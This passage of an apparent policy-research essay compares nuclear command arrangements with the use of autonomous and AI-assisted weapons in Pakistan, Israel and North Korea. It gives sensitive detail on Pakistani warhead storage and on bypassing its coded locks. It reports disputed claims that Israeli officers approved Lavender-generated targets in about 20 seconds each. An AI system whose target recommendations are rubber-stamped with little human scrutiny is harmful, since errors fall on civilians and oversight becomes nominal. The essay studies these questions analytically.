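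India keeps nuclear weapons away from its own officers but is relaxed about machines in conventional war, where the carry-over hypothesis predicts more caution. The substitution hypothesis doesn't explain this well either. India's politicians fear that nuclear weapons would give the generals political power, and a loitering munition has little effect on the generals' power. The army operates the munitions, so they replace no officers, and they spare pilots a dangerous mission against air defences. Any army that could buy them would want them for that purpose, as the separation hypothesis predicts.

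## Pakistan: early delegation in a crisis

India and Pakistan both keep their nuclear weapons unassembled in peacetime, but Pakistan plans to assemble them much sooner in a crisis. Its army may need them to stop an invasion, so field commanders have to receive them while orders can still get through. *Pakistan nuclear weapons, 2025* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the country has about 170 warheads and could have around 200 by the late 2020s.

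### From storage to launch

The National Command Authority, a council of ministers and senior officers chaired by the prime minister, formally controls the weapons. Military officers run its secretariat, the Strategic Plans Division (SPD), which handles storage, budgets, war plans and every movement of a nuclear weapon. Arceneaux concludes that the military holds the authority in practice, although civilians hold it on paper.

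In peacetime the SPD keeps the fissile cores apart from the detonators, and the warheads apart from the missiles and aircraft, which belong to the armed services. Samar Mubarik Mund, a former director of a state weapons complex, said in 2013 that each warhead was stored as three or four parts in separate locations, and that technicians would assemble it "only at the eleventh hour". Analysts cited by Arceneaux put the distance between them at ten kilometres or less, and some think all the parts may be at one site. Three rings of guards, fences, sensors and counter-intelligence teams surround the stores.

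In a crisis, the SPD would have the parts joined and the warheads fitted to missiles or loaded onto aircraft. General Khalid Kidwai, who ran the SPD from 2000 to 2013, said this could happen "very quickly". F-16 fighters, for example, could fly to airfields near the underground stores to collect their bombs. Every step requires at least two people to act together, and some require three.

The weapons also have coded locks, which Pakistani officers call Pak-PALs. Kidwai said they need twelve-character codes of letters and numbers, though it is unclear whether that means one lock or several with shorter codes. Unlike India, which holds its codes centrally, Pakistan probably keeps them at the bases, according to Mahmud Durrani, a retired general who later became national security adviser. The army appears to split each code between a group commander and a unit commander, so two officers on the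 spot could unlock a weapon.

Pakistani units may not need the code, because technical teams at the bases can probably bypass the locks. Feroz Hassan Khan, a former SPD official, wrote that the units must be "technically self-sufficient" so that they can launch without orders. A commander who has lost contact with headquarters therefore appears able to decide alone to use nuclear weapons. In peacetime the main obstacle is that the commander has no complete weapon. Once the weapon is assembled, the locks would be a bigger obstacle to a thief than to the unit holding it.

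Pakistan has also used the start of this process as a threat. In February 2019, after Indian aircraft bombed a site near the town of Balakot, Pakistan convened the National Command Authority, and an official told journalists, "I hope you know what the [National Command Authority] means". The prime minister reportedly called another meeting on 10 May 2025, during the fighting with India, but the defence minister then said it had never happened. The four days of strikes, some on air bases, ought to be the kind of crisis in which conditional control leads to early release. It is not publicly known whether Pakistan moved or assembled any warheads.

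### India's conventional superiority

Pakistan's nuclear programme grew out of a conventional defeat. In 1971 India intervened in a revolt in East Pakistan and beat the Pakistani army there within weeks, and the province became Bangladesh. Prime Minister Zulfikar Ali Bhutto started the weapons programme in January 1972, more than two years before India's first nuclear test.

The gap has since widened. From the two countries' nuclear tests in 1998 until Arceneaux wrote in 2019, India spent an average of $44.1 billion a year on its armed forces and Pakistan $7.9 billion. Pakistan spent a larger share of its national income, 3.84 per cent against India's 2.65 per cent. Lahore and the roads linking Pakistan's main cities lie close to the Indian border. Khan told Arceneaux that he would expect an Indian breakthrough within one or two weeks.

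Some scholars think Pakistan is safer than these figures suggest. Walter Ladwig argues that rugged terrain and the positions of Pakistan's troops would prevent India from making quick gains, and Christopher Clary notes that India has gained less military power from its spending than it should have. Arceneaux replies that India could still break through away from the disputed line in Kashmir, and that Pakistan will fall further behind as India's economy grows. What Pakistani generals believe matters more for predicting the posture, and they have built a weapon for a war in which Indian forces break through.

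Pakistan's Nasr is a nuclear missile with a range of 60 to 70 kilometres that entered service around 2013. It can't reach India's major cities, so its likely targets are Indian troops, possibly on Pakistani soil. Kidwai said it was a response to Cold Start, the Indian plan for a quick, limited invasion. Pakistan expected eight or nine brigades, about 32,000 to 36,000 troops, to attack within two to four days.

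In a war like that, Pakistan would face what Khan calls a deployment dilemma. India can destroy launchers that are too far forward, but launchers that are too far back can't reach their targets. If commanders receive control early, one of them may fire without permission, but if Pakistan waits, its communications may fail first. India would also have a strong reason to attack any Nasr battery it saw moving up, before the battery could fire.

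### Coups, a smuggler and staff screening

Arceneaux attributes Pakistan's tight peacetime control to instability at home. The armed forces have taken power four times since independence in 1947, and a struggle over the nuclear programme followed each change of regime. Bhutto put a friend in charge of the atomic energy commission and had him report directly to the prime minister. General Zia ul-Haq overthrew Bhutto in 1977 and took the programme for the army. When Bhutto's daughter Benazir won an election in 1988, she could become prime minister only after promising, among other things, "not to alter nuclear policy".

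In 1993 the army chief forced the president and the prime minister to resign, and the president handed the nuclear files to the army. Another military ruler, General Pervez Musharraf, wrote the army's control into an ordinance in 2007, a year before elected politicians returned to government.

The other worry is insiders. Abdul Qadeer Khan, the scientist who brought stolen enrichment designs home from the Netherlands, passed nuclear technology to Iran and others. After the scandal, the SPD set up its own security division and began screening everyone in the programme. Every two years it reviews their associates, political ties, finances, and physical and mental health. Kidwai said in 2015 that nuclear security in Pakistan was "a non-issue". The United States has been less confident, and reportedly drew up plans to remove the weapons if Pakistan lost control of them.

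The army runs Pakistan's arsenal, so the people in charge of it don't share Indian politicians' fear of the army. They fear civilian rivals, thieves and the occasional extremist in their own ranks. An institution can shut out rivals by controlling appointments and budgets, so keeping warheads in pieces is mainly useful against thieves and extremists.

### The new chain of command

In November 2025 parliament passed the 27th constitutional amendment, which abolished the post of chairman of the joint chiefs of staff and made the army chief, Field Marshal Asim Munir, head of all three services as chief of defence forces. Chatham House's *Pakistan’s 27th constitutional amendment moves it one step closer to authoritarian rule* (2025) notes that the new post includes full command of the SPD.

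The amendment also created the post of commander of the National Strategic Command, which brings the nuclear units of the army, navy and air force under one headquarters. The commander must be an army general. The prime minister appoints the commander on Munir's recommendation, and no court can hear a challenge to the appointment, according to the Pakistani newspaper The Express Tribune. General Syed Aamer Raza became the first commander in July 2026. Retired Indian generals writing in The Quint (2026) point out that he had never served in the SPD or in the army's nuclear command.

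On 20 August 2026 the National Assembly also amended the law on the National Command Authority, after the opposition walked out (The Express Tribune's *NA passes Defence Forces Act 2026, amendments to National Command Authority Act* (2026)). The Quint had reported in July that the changes would probably make Munir deputy chairman of the authority and keep the prime minister as chairman.

Commentators disagree about how much the amendment matters. In ThePrint's *Op Sindoor shifted something in Pakistani nuclear command structure* (2026), two analysts from an Indian think tank argue that real control has moved from the National Command Authority to the army. But according to Arceneaux, the army had been in control since 1993, and army officers had held the chairman's post, which the amendment abolished, for 15 of its 18 occupants. The amendment seems mostly to have made army control official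 and given the navy and the air force less say. Indian authors also have reason to present Pakistan's arrangements as alarming.

The new rocket force may do more to change when Pakistan would release its nuclear weapons. The prime minister announced the Army Rocket Force Command in August 2025, three months after the fighting with India. Pakistan had previously kept conventional and nuclear missiles together under the National Command Authority, leaving India to guess which were nuclear (South Asian Voices, 2025). The new force has only conventional missiles, and the SPD keeps the nuclear ones (Small Wars Journal, *Pakistan's Army Rocket Force*, 2025).

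If its conventional rockets can hit Indian bases and columns, Pakistan can use them before the Nasr and wait longer to release nuclear weapons. Separating conventional from nuclear missiles may also make a crisis safer, since India would have less reason to treat every missile launcher as a nuclear one. This depends on India being able to tell the two kinds of launcher apart during a war.

### Is the army still a domestic threat?

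In Arceneaux's decision tree, Pakistan has conditional control because it faces a strong enemy nearby and a threat to the regime. The usual evidence for that threat is the army's record of coups. But an army that already dominates the government, and whose chief has lifelong immunity from prosecution, has little reason to stage one.

Arceneaux's definition still applies to Pakistan, since it covers armed rebellion and mass protest as well as coups. Militants fight the state in the north-west, and in May 2023 supporters of the jailed former prime minister Imran Khan ransacked the residence of the army's commander in Lahore. In November 2026, Andreopoulos warned in *For Pakistan's army, with greater power comes greater impunity* of what Munir's greater powers would mean for political opponents and protest movements. An army that cracks down on protesters presumably sees them as a danger, so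 the regime still counts as threatened, although in the theory's terms the army is now the target of the threat rather than its source.

On that reading, the threat to the regime can come from soldiers when civilians rule and from civilians when soldiers rule. It is then hard to imagine Pakistan without such a threat, so the second question in the tree is not much use there. Arceneaux criticises Feaver's theory of civil-military stability because it can't explain what happens when the military takes over the state. The criticism partly applies to the tree too.

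One version of the prediction could still fail. If Munir became so secure that the regime no longer felt threatened, the tree would place Pakistan with Cold War France, whose field units held assembled weapons even in peacetime. The analysts in ThePrint expect battlefield commanders to gain more freedom under the new structure, but they offer no evidence that Pakistan has changed how it stores warheads.

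### The case for a machine

In theory, Pakistan should be the best candidate for replacing officers with machines. Its generals need to be able to fire quickly and have reason to fear misuse, so the vulnerability and substitution hypotheses both predict this. A colonel with a Nasr battery, cut off from headquarters as Indian tanks approach, might panic or sympathise with militants, and a machine would do neither. Pakistan could also copy the Soviet Perimeter system and use sensors to determine when the colonel receives the code, which would be a stricter control than a lock that the battery's own technicians can open.

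In the worked example with invented numbers, a machine had to beat both the officers and central control. If Indian strikes had a 20 per cent chance of cutting off the leaders, the machine could launch falsely in up to 1 per cent of crises and still beat central control. But if screening had reduced the officers' false-launch rate to 0.2 per cent, the machine's rate would have to be lower than that. Pakistan's exposed position makes a machine more attractive, but its screening programme reduces that appeal.

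A machine would probably also do worse in Pakistan than in the Soviet Union, because the conditions it would have to recognise are much vaguer. Perimeter was designed to detect nuclear explosions. In 2002 Kidwai listed the conditions under which Pakistan would use nuclear weapons: India conquers a large part of its territory, destroys a large part of its army or air force, strangles its economy, or destabilises the country from within. Sensors can count tanks, but somebody has to decide how much territory counts as "a large part". Any fixed number would also undermine Pakistan's strategy, which depends on India not knowing how far it can go.

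The strongest reply is based on Schelling's example of a driver in a game of chicken who throws away the steering wheel. India might doubt that a Pakistani leader would use nuclear weapons on Pakistani soil and invite massive retaliation. An automatic trigger that India knew about would remove that doubt. This argument should appeal to Pakistan more than to most states, but Pakistan has instead relied on showing that its officers can fire. It does this with the Nasr and with statements like Kidwai's in May 2024 that Pakistan "does not have a No First Use policy".

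The officers also have reason to oppose automation, since the army would be giving up custody of the weapons. If Munir can remove generals he distrusts, he has less need to automate their jobs to guard against disloyalty. *Asim Munir's Expanding Power In Pakistan* (Pramanick, 2026) describes the significant powers over personnel that he gained in the new command structure.

There is no public evidence that Pakistan has automated any part of a launch decision. The country has no early-warning satellites, and a missile from India could arrive within minutes, so warning software would have little data and almost no time. Arceneaux finds that Pakistan has responded to its arsenal's vulnerability by building more kinds of launcher. It is also developing a nuclear cruise missile for submarines. Arceneaux expects the submarines to stay near port in peacetime with their warheads ashore, which would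 extend conditional control to the sea.

Horowitz named Pakistan as a state that might be tempted to automate. Outsiders have seen no sign that it has done so, but Pakistan says so little about its nuclear forces that they might not know.

### Pakistan's call for a ban

Pakistan has long opposed autonomous weapons in conventional war. It was the first country to call for a ban, at the UN Human Rights Council in May 2013. In 2016 a Pakistani ambassador presided over the conference that set up the expert group on these weapons in Geneva, and in 2023 Pakistan submitted its own proposal for a binding treaty.

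Pakistan's diplomats argue on moral grounds that a machine should not decide to kill, because it can't exercise the judgement that the laws of war require. Their strategic argument is that states will go to war more easily if they can fight without risking their own soldiers, and that the people on the other side will suffer. Pakistan already had experience of this by 2013, as American drones had been striking targets in its north-west for nearly a decade. Those drones had human pilots, but Pakistan concluded that a country with such weapons will use them against a country that lacks them.

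India has since become the main example. In September 2025 Pakistan's defence minister told the UN Security Council that in May one nuclear-armed state had for the first time used autonomous munitions against another. He presumably meant India's use of the Harop, though the public evidence does not fully support the claim.

### Drones, software and money

Pakistan's weapons are broadly consistent with its diplomacy. Human crews operate its best-known drones and decide when they fire. These include the home-built Burraq, which first killed militants in 2015, and the armed drones Pakistan has bought from China and Turkey.

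Pakistan's navy makes the same exceptions as other navies. Its Chinese-built frigates carry a rapid-firing gun that can engage incoming missiles automatically, much like the Phalanx. A treaty that banned only weapons outside human control could allow such guns, because the crew supervises them.

The armed forces do want AI, and the air force opened a centre for artificial intelligence and computing in 2020. Quwa's *Beyond the ‘Multi-Domain Operations’ Buzzword* reports that the military is building joint commands for rockets and space, and possibly one for drones, all under Munir. As with India, we can't tell from these plans which decisions the machines would make. A drone command under one chief would suit a ruler who wants to control more firepower through fewer people, as the substitution hypothesis predicts, but it would also suit any general who wants a bigger force.

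Lack of money limits how far Pakistan can automate its forces. The government raised the defence budget by about a fifth after the fighting in 2025, while cutting its total spending and relying on a loan from the International Monetary Fund. Pakistan buys many of its advanced drones abroad, so it gets whatever degree of automation its suppliers offer. Still, cheap drones that recognise tanks by themselves could be more attractive to Pakistan than to India, because they cost far less than fighter jets.

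### Does Pakistan want a ban because it is losing?

A sceptic would say that Pakistan backs a ban on autonomous weapons because India has more money and engineers and would win an arms race in them. Pakistan's conduct elsewhere supports this. Since 2009 it has blocked negotiations in Geneva on a treaty to end the production of fissile material for weapons, because such a treaty would lock in India's larger stocks. Both positions help Pakistan compete with India. It also abstained in the UN vote on AI in nuclear command, where it might one day want the freedom to automate.

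Weakness can't be the whole explanation for Pakistan's opposition to autonomous weapons. North Korea is also weaker than its enemies, yet it opposed the General Assembly's 2024 resolution on them. In 2013, India had few autonomous weapons for Pakistan to fear, and the drones over Pakistan were American. Pakistan may also object on moral grounds, even if its position serves its interests.

But the sceptic is probably right about what would follow if the talks failed. If Pakistan wants a ban mainly to restrain India, its campaign shows little about how far it trusts machines, and it would have no reason to hold back once India deployed weapons that search for targets on their own. The fissile material dispute suggests Pakistan would then deploy its own. When it could not stop India from producing more material, it kept its own reactors running and built new ones.

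## Israel: tight nuclear control and wide use of machines in conventional war

Arceneaux's decision tree is clearly wrong only about Israel, where it predicts that officers hold usable nuclear weapons in peacetime. Israel is also one of the countries that have gone furthest in letting machines attack in conventional war. It is therefore a good test of the separation hypothesis, that a state's nuclear posture is a poor guide to how much it will delegate to machines. But Israel does not admit to having nuclear weapons, so there is little good evidence on its nuclear command.

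### An arsenal that Israel does not acknowledge

Since the mid-1960s, Israeli governments have promised that Israel "will not be the first to introduce nuclear weapons to the Middle East". In September 1969, President Richard Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir secretly agreed that the United States would tolerate Israel's nuclear arsenal as long as Israel did not declare or test it. Outside estimates range from fewer than 100 warheads to about 300. The BESA Center (2026), an Israeli think tank, still calls the policy "deliberate nuclear ambiguity".

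The fullest public account of the command system is by Avner Cohen, who has written two books on the Israeli bomb. *Israel's NC3 Profile* (Cohen 2019) draws on the programme's history because nothing firm is known about the present arrangements. Some of that history depends on the memories of retired officials, and the founding documents are still secret. Arceneaux's account of Israel relies largely on an earlier chapter by Cohen, so their agreement should not count as two independent findings.

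### Civilian custody

David Ben-Gurion, Israel's first prime minister, set up the nuclear programme in the 1950s and put a scientist and Shimon Peres, a defence ministry administrator, in charge of it. He kept the generals and almost all of his cabinet out of the project. In 1962 a small group of politicians debated whether to build the armed forces around nuclear weapons. Ben-Gurion decided that the army would stay conventional, and the prime minister kept control of the bomb as a kind of insurance. In 1966 his successor, Levi Eshkol, put the programme under a secret civilian agency. The prime minister had the final say on its policy, while the defence ministry supplied its budget and security.

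Just before the Six-Day War of June 1967, Israel assembled two or three improvised nuclear devices. Yitzhak Ya'akov, then a colonel in charge of weapons development, told Cohen in 1999 that he had drafted a plan to explode one in an empty part of the Sinai desert if all else failed. One helicopter would carry the device and the civilians responsible for it, and another would carry Ya'akov's soldiers. The civilian head of the agency was in overall charge. Ya'akov was vague about who had custody, but Cohen got the impression that the military never did. Cohen doubts that Israel could really have carried out the plan.

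After the bargain with Nixon, a committee of senior officials had to work out what "not introducing" nuclear weapons meant in practice. It decided that Israel should keep its weapons unassembled. The agency's employees held the nuclear cores, and the armed forces held the aircraft and missiles. Strictly speaking, Israel then had only the parts for nuclear weapons.

### October 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October 1973, and within a day they had taken the east bank of the Suez Canal and much of the Golan Heights. On 7 October the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, feared for Israel's existence. According to testimony that Cohen finds credible, Dayan asked at the end of a war cabinet meeting for permission to ready nuclear weapons for a possible demonstration, to save time later. Meir refused, and other ministers supported her.

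Other evidence suggests that somebody had nuclear components moved to air bases that day. Cohen suspects Dayan or his aide Tzvi Zur, but cannot tell whether Meir knew. Storing the parts separately did give the leaders some hours to think. But if Dayan acted alone, a member of the government bypassed the prime minister, and keeping the bomb away from soldiers did not protect against that.

The journalist Seymour Hersh alleged that Israel used the alert to blackmail the United States into sending more help. A later study that Cohen co-wrote concluded that the steps were precautions and that Israel did not mean them as a signal to anyone.

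### Two decision-makers and six submarines

Hersh also wrote in 1991 that nobody could arm or fire a nuclear weapon without the approval of the prime minister, the defence minister and the army's chief of staff, and that Israel later added the head of the air force. No other source has confirmed this. There is better evidence for a simpler rule. Ehud Barak, who has been both prime minister and defence minister, said in an interview that two people, usually the prime minister and the defence minister, must make every key decision about Israel's "strategic means". If one person holds both posts, another minister has to take part.

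Barak's rule concerns authority and doesn't establish who would be physically able to launch. Outsiders believe Israel added coded locks to its warheads in the 1980s and 1990s, but they don't know who holds the codes.

The submarines are the biggest gap in what is known. Israel decided in the early 1990s to build a force that could retaliate from the sea, after it failed to detect Iraq's nuclear weapons programme, and Germany shared much of the cost of the first three boats. Israel had five by 2019 and expected a sixth in 2020. Analysts widely presume they are nuclear-armed. Cohen does not know whether the weapons are aboard in peacetime, whether they are assembled, or whether sailors or civilians look after them. As in India's case, Israel may not have kept the old separation on its submarines.

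### How Arceneaux and Narang classify Israel

Arceneaux classifies Israel's posture as assertive, although the tree predicts delegative control. Arceneaux argues that Israel faced no stronger enemy, noting that it won decisively in 1967, prevailed in the costly war of 1973 and then made peace with Egypt.

The tree wrongly predicts delegative control for Israel whether or not Israel is judged to have faced a stronger enemy. Israel's leaders did fear a conventional defeat in October 1973, but the tree also predicts delegative control for a secure regime with a strong enemy nearby. For a state without a stronger enemy, it predicts assertive control if the regime is under threat from within or the armed forces have little organisational autonomy, and Arceneaux judges that neither was true of Israel.

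Israel's promise not to introduce nuclear weapons, which the tree leaves out, may better explain its tight control. Israel interpreted the promise as a duty to keep the weapons unassembled, so it could not give complete bombs to its air force, however much it trusted the pilots. If so, the tight control reflects diplomacy and Ben-Gurion's secrecy more than distrust of officers. Cohen's history supports this reading, although Cohen does not offer it as a correction to Arceneaux.

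Narang places Israel among the states that would release their weapons in the middle of a war, if at all, because for most of the Cold War it hoped to frighten the United States into helping. Israel could try to do this by showing a weapon or testing one in the desert, which might need only support units, so the military might never gain the ability to use one. Ya'akov's plan fits this well, since his soldiers were there to escort and assist the civilians. The 1973 alert, which Narang cites as an example, fits less well if Cohen's study is right that Israel was not trying to send a signal. Narang's description also covers a period before Israel had its submarines.

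For the Cold War at least, both scholars conclude that officers could not launch in peacetime.

### Weapons that attack by themselves

During the 1982 war in Lebanon, Israel used decoy drones and radar-homing missiles with great success against enemy air defences. It drew on that experience to develop the Harpy, a loitering munition that attacks radars. The crew decides in advance where it may attack. The Harpy flies there on a programmed route or by satellite navigation, switches on its sensor and searches. If it can't find its preferred target, it can look for another. Nobody approves the attack itself, so the human is out of the loop.

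In 2017 Boulanin and Verbruggen found only four loitering weapons in service that could find, track and attack targets on their own once launched, all of them Israeli: the Harpy, its successor the Harpy NG, the Harop and the Orbiter 1K. All but the original Harpy also let an operator choose the target. Israeli manufacturers seem to have reserved the fully automatic mode for attacking radars. When the target is an armoured vehicle, an operator watches through the weapon's camera and can call off the attack until a few seconds before impact.

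The United States, Britain and Germany all began work on similar weapons but cancelled them, partly because of cost and technical problems and partly because letting a machine choose targets was controversial. The US Air Force reportedly did not want a weapon that it could not control at all times. Israel completed its weapon and exported it. The carry-over hypothesis predicts the opposite, since the United States and Britain had trusted their officers with nuclear weapons and Israel had not.

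Israel's defensive weapons are less unusual. Iron Dome, which shoots down rockets, calculates where each one will land and whether to intercept it. It can run with a human in the loop or on the loop, depending on the threat, and the public record does not show how often Israel uses the more automatic mode.

Trophy, which protects tanks from missiles and rockets, gives its crew even less to do because it has to detect and destroy the projectile in a fraction of a second. Boulanin and Verbruggen cite an estimate that a protection system with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds could stop a typical anti-tank missile only if it was fired from at least 400 metres away. The crew can't approve each shot but can switch the system off. On an uncrewed vehicle, Trophy reportedly shuts down if it loses contact with its operator. Israel used Trophy in Gaza in 2014 and lost far fewer armoured vehicles than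 in Lebanon in 2006. The system reportedly harmed no civilians.

Israel has also used Sentry Tech, a gun turret that can detect and track people automatically, to guard its border with Gaza. Unlike the other systems, it is used against people.

### Target lists in Gaza

After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, the Israeli military bombed Gaza faster than it ever had. It said it had hit 15,000 targets by 10 November, about 430 a day and more than twice the total for the 51-day war of 2014. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reported more than 22,000 by mid-December.

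Two pieces of software helped find these targets. Habsora, Hebrew for "the Gospel", suggests buildings and other objects that may have a military use. Lavender connects data about people. The military describes Lavender as a database, but several unnamed Israeli intelligence officers have described it as a list of people to kill.

Abraham (2024) published their account in *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for the magazine +972. As Fortune (2024) summarises it, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from one to 100, based on how many characteristics they shared with known militants. People with high scores became potential targets, as many as 37,000 at one point. The training data included some civil defence workers. The officers said the military knew the system was right only about 90 per cent of the time. Fortune could not verify any of these claims.

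One source quoted in a Longreads extract (2024) reported spending about "20 seconds" approving each target, mainly to check that it was a man, and said that people often served as a "rubber stamp". Early in the war, according to the same extract, officers did not have to examine the raw intelligence or find out why the machine had picked someone.

If those figures are right, one officer could have approved all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. If one name in ten was wrong, the list included about 3,700 people who were not militants.

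Israel's military, the IDF (2024), rejects the account in a statement last updated in October 2026. It says it is "completely false" that the tools select targets on their own or that it uses them to break international law. It says a trained analyst has to check each suggestion against the underlying sources, an authorised intelligence officer has to approve the target, and a commander then decides whether to strike after weighing the expected harm to civilians. It also says a name in Lavender is not enough to make someone a target. In an earlier reply, published by The Guardian as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), the military called Lavender "simply a database".

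The two accounts agree that a person approved each target but differ on how carefully that person had to check. Both might be partly true, since written procedures and wartime practice can differ, but they conflict directly on whether officers were free to adopt Lavender's suggestions without examining them. Records of how long analysts spent on each name would settle this, but the military has not published any.

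Other evidence supports parts of each account. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four digital tools the military used in Gaza and found that they relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. The Jerusalem Post reports that the military told The Washington Post its tools had, if anything, "minimized collateral damage". But Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), a law blog's comparison of the two accounts, notes that the military does not seem to deny using the technology to produce targets on a large scale.

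Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, cites an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting two days into the war. The chief of staff reported 1,500 strikes, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why there had not been 5,000, and the chief of staff replied that the army did not have that many approved targets. Ben Daniel, who regards the war as a genocide, argues that AI supplied the missing targets and made mass bombing look like thousands of separate legal decisions. The essay is an accusation, but the mechanism it describes is plausible. Analysts who receive hundreds of suggested targets a day, and whose commanders want them all approved, will have trouble rejecting many.

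Gaza's health ministry had recorded more than 72,000 deaths by February 2026. Nobody outside the military can tell how many of these deaths came from strikes the software suggested.

### The fighting with Iran

Israel used AI differently against Iran, where it had far fewer targets and much more time to choose them. In June 2025 it attacked Iran's nuclear sites, air defences and military leaders. An officer said AI had helped sift the data Israel had collected (Euronews, 2025). Israel also changed the course of missiles in flight as their targets moved. It followed Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the missile and air forces of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, from an office to a nearby apartment and killed him there.

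In December 2025 the military set up a division for AI, partly because of lessons from that war. A second war began on 28 February 2026, when an Israeli strike killed Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Israel targets Iran’s leaders with lethal expertise using new AI platform* (2026) reports that Israel claimed to have killed more than 250 other senior officials within a month. Israeli officials said a new classified platform searched data from hacked street cameras, payment systems and internet hubs for clues to the leaders' locations.

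But people had been following the same leaders for a long time. Israeli intelligence had monitored Khamenei's meetings with his closest advisers for much of the previous year. Its targeting teams had spent many months building the list of Iranian targets, according to Ynet's *This is how the IDF's 'target bank' was built for Iran*. The intelligence could also be wrong. In March Israel bombed a building in Qom where it expected dozens of clerics to be discussing Khamenei's successor, but they were meeting online. An Israeli official later said the aim was to stop the meeting.

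AI also did much of the routine work of the war. Ynet's *Shaping the new battlefield* describes Tashan, which finds missile launchers immediately after they fire so that the air force can destroy them, and Rom, which detects hostile drones and warns troops. AI also helped to plan and synchronise hundreds of air force actions at once, which used to need large teams. A senior officer said that "AI agents", programs that carry out complex tasks independently, were already at work in classified systems, but did not say which ones.

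Officials insist that people still decide. One of them told reporters that the military does not let AI make decisions by itself, especially about life and death, as CTech's *From drones to warnings* recounts. In Ynet's *Seconds that save lives*, an officer says that commanders receive "data-driven recommendations for action", and the article also mentions criticism inside the military of relying on such systems too much. Dawn reports that experts think AI helped to choose targets for the Israeli and American strikes, though the exact uses are unconfirmed for Israel. (American officials have acknowledged using it for that, as Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, notes.)

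### Why Israel is strict with one weapon and permissive with others

Analysts often attribute Israel's reliance on machines to the short warning it gets of attacks or to its wish to protect its soldiers, but neither reason explains every system.

| System | Person's part in each attack | Would a human decision come too late? | Does it spare Israeli troops? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trophy | None, but the crew can switch it off | Yes | Yes |
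| Iron Dome | Approves or supervises, depending on the mode | Sometimes | It mainly protects towns |
| Harpy | None after launch | No | Yes, it keeps pilots away from air defences |
| Habsora and Lavender | Approves each target, with disputed care | No | Not directly |
| Platform used against Iran's leaders | Chooses the target | Rarely | Not directly |

Short warning times explain why Israel automated its defensive systems, and any government with the same enemies would probably do the same. They don't explain why officers spent only 20 seconds checking each suspected militant Lavender identified. These targets were not incoming missiles, so the officers could have spent an hour on each name if their commanders had accepted fewer strikes.

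The wish to avoid casualties explains the Harpy and Trophy. It explains the target lists less well, because pilots run much the same risk whether an analyst or a computer proposes the target. Bombing may have spared some soldiers from fighting on the ground, but a military can bomb without automated lists.

A strong technology industry made all these systems possible, and exports gave the industry a reason to keep improving the Harpy. But the United States, Britain and Germany also had the engineers to build such a weapon and gave it up, so industry can explain how Israel was able to delegate but not why it was willing to. Israel may have been willing because senior officers wanted the machines. Abraham identified the commander of Unit 8200, the military's signals intelligence unit, as the author of a 2021 book on combining human and artificial intelligence. Sagan's account of military interests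 would predict this, since software that finds more targets gives officers more to command and takes nothing away from them.

The harm a mistake would do to the Israeli state best explains why it controls nuclear weapons tightly but uses machines widely in conventional war. An unauthorised nuclear launch could destroy Israel, and even openly declaring its bomb would end its bargain with Washington. A wrongly chosen target in Gaza kills innocent people but does the Israeli government far less harm. Under the cost model, a leader who loses little from an error will accept a machine that makes many. The same reasoning fits the differences within conventional war. Israel lets a machine attack radars unaided, has an operator watch when the target is a vehicle, and had people follow Khamenei for months. The unnamed officers said they checked Lavender's names so briefly partly because most people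 on the list were unimportant.

The Israeli case supports the separation hypothesis. Leaders can apply the same rough calculation to every weapon and still reach opposite conclusions about delegation, so knowing how they control nuclear weapons does not help an analyst predict how much they will delegate to machines in conventional war. The case fits the substitution hypothesis less well, because Israel's machines let officers whom the politicians trust do more. The vulnerability hypothesis predicts little nuclear automation in a state that has long had the region's only nuclear weapons. There is no sign of any in Israel, but the hypothesis is hard to test because secrecy could hide it.

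### What would count against separation

The contrast holds only if the unnamed officers are right about Gaza. The procedure in the military's statement looks quite similar to Barak's nuclear rule, since neither lets one person decide alone. If records showed that analysts and commanders had followed the military's procedure for each target, Israel would look strict at both the nuclear and conventional levels, which would support the carry-over hypothesis.

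Evidence that Israel's submarine crews can launch without a code from shore would also support carry-over. It would show that Israel trusts some officers with nuclear weapons, which would make its trust in machines unsurprising. Arceneaux's tree would then fit Israel too, at least at sea.

Israel's nuclear and conventional systems may also be less separate than they look. According to Cohen, observers generally presume that the nuclear command network shares resources with the government's national emergency management system, which has an underground headquarters in Jerusalem. In 2026 a new unit in the military's directorate for computers and communications was leading research on using AI to improve public warnings and predict where missiles would land. If the prime minister and the defence minister based a nuclear decision on warnings from such software, Israel's reliance on machines in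 conventional war would have extended to its nuclear command, even with the rule requiring two decision-makers.

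## North Korea: one man's authority and a law on automatic retaliation

Only Kim Jong Un can order North Korea's forces to use nuclear weapons. This protects him from rivals at home, but it also gives enemies a single target, because crews who wait for his order may never fire if he is dead. South Korea's "Kill Chain" and "Korea Massive Punishment and Retaliation" concepts call for precision strikes on missile launchers and decision-making bodies, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea’s Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime’s Strategic Posture* (2026).

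The arsenal is growing quickly. *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine* (Han, 2026) estimates that North Korea had roughly 60 to 100 weapons in July 2026 and could make enough plutonium and highly enriched uranium for another 7 to 18 a year. If production continued at that rate, it would have roughly 120 to 260 weapons by mid-2035. SIPRI estimated that in January 2025 it had about 50 assembled warheads and material for up to 40 more, so estimates depend partly on whether they count finished weapons or the material for them.

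More launchers in more places are harder for an enemy to destroy but also harder for Kim to command. A mobile unit hidden in a remote valley may survive the first strikes but lose contact with Pyongyang.

### Five possible arrangements

*Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly*, a 2022 analysis from the North Korea-focused website 38 North, describes five ways Kim could pass on a launch order.

| Model | What happens if Kim can't give orders | Main drawback for Kim |
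|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Units carry out an order Kim prepared earlier | No flexibility, and enemies have a strong reason to target him |
| Devolution | A designated successor decides | The successor may become a rival, or may choose not to retaliate |
| Delegation | Officers can act only if Kim has already ordered a strike and left them the details | Kim may give the order too late, or too early |
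| Pre-delegation | Officers may launch under conditions Kim set | An officer may misjudge the situation, and Kim would be admitting that others can decide |
| Hybrid | Officers with short-range weapons may launch, while long-range units wait for Kim | The dangers of pre-delegation, confined to a few elite units |

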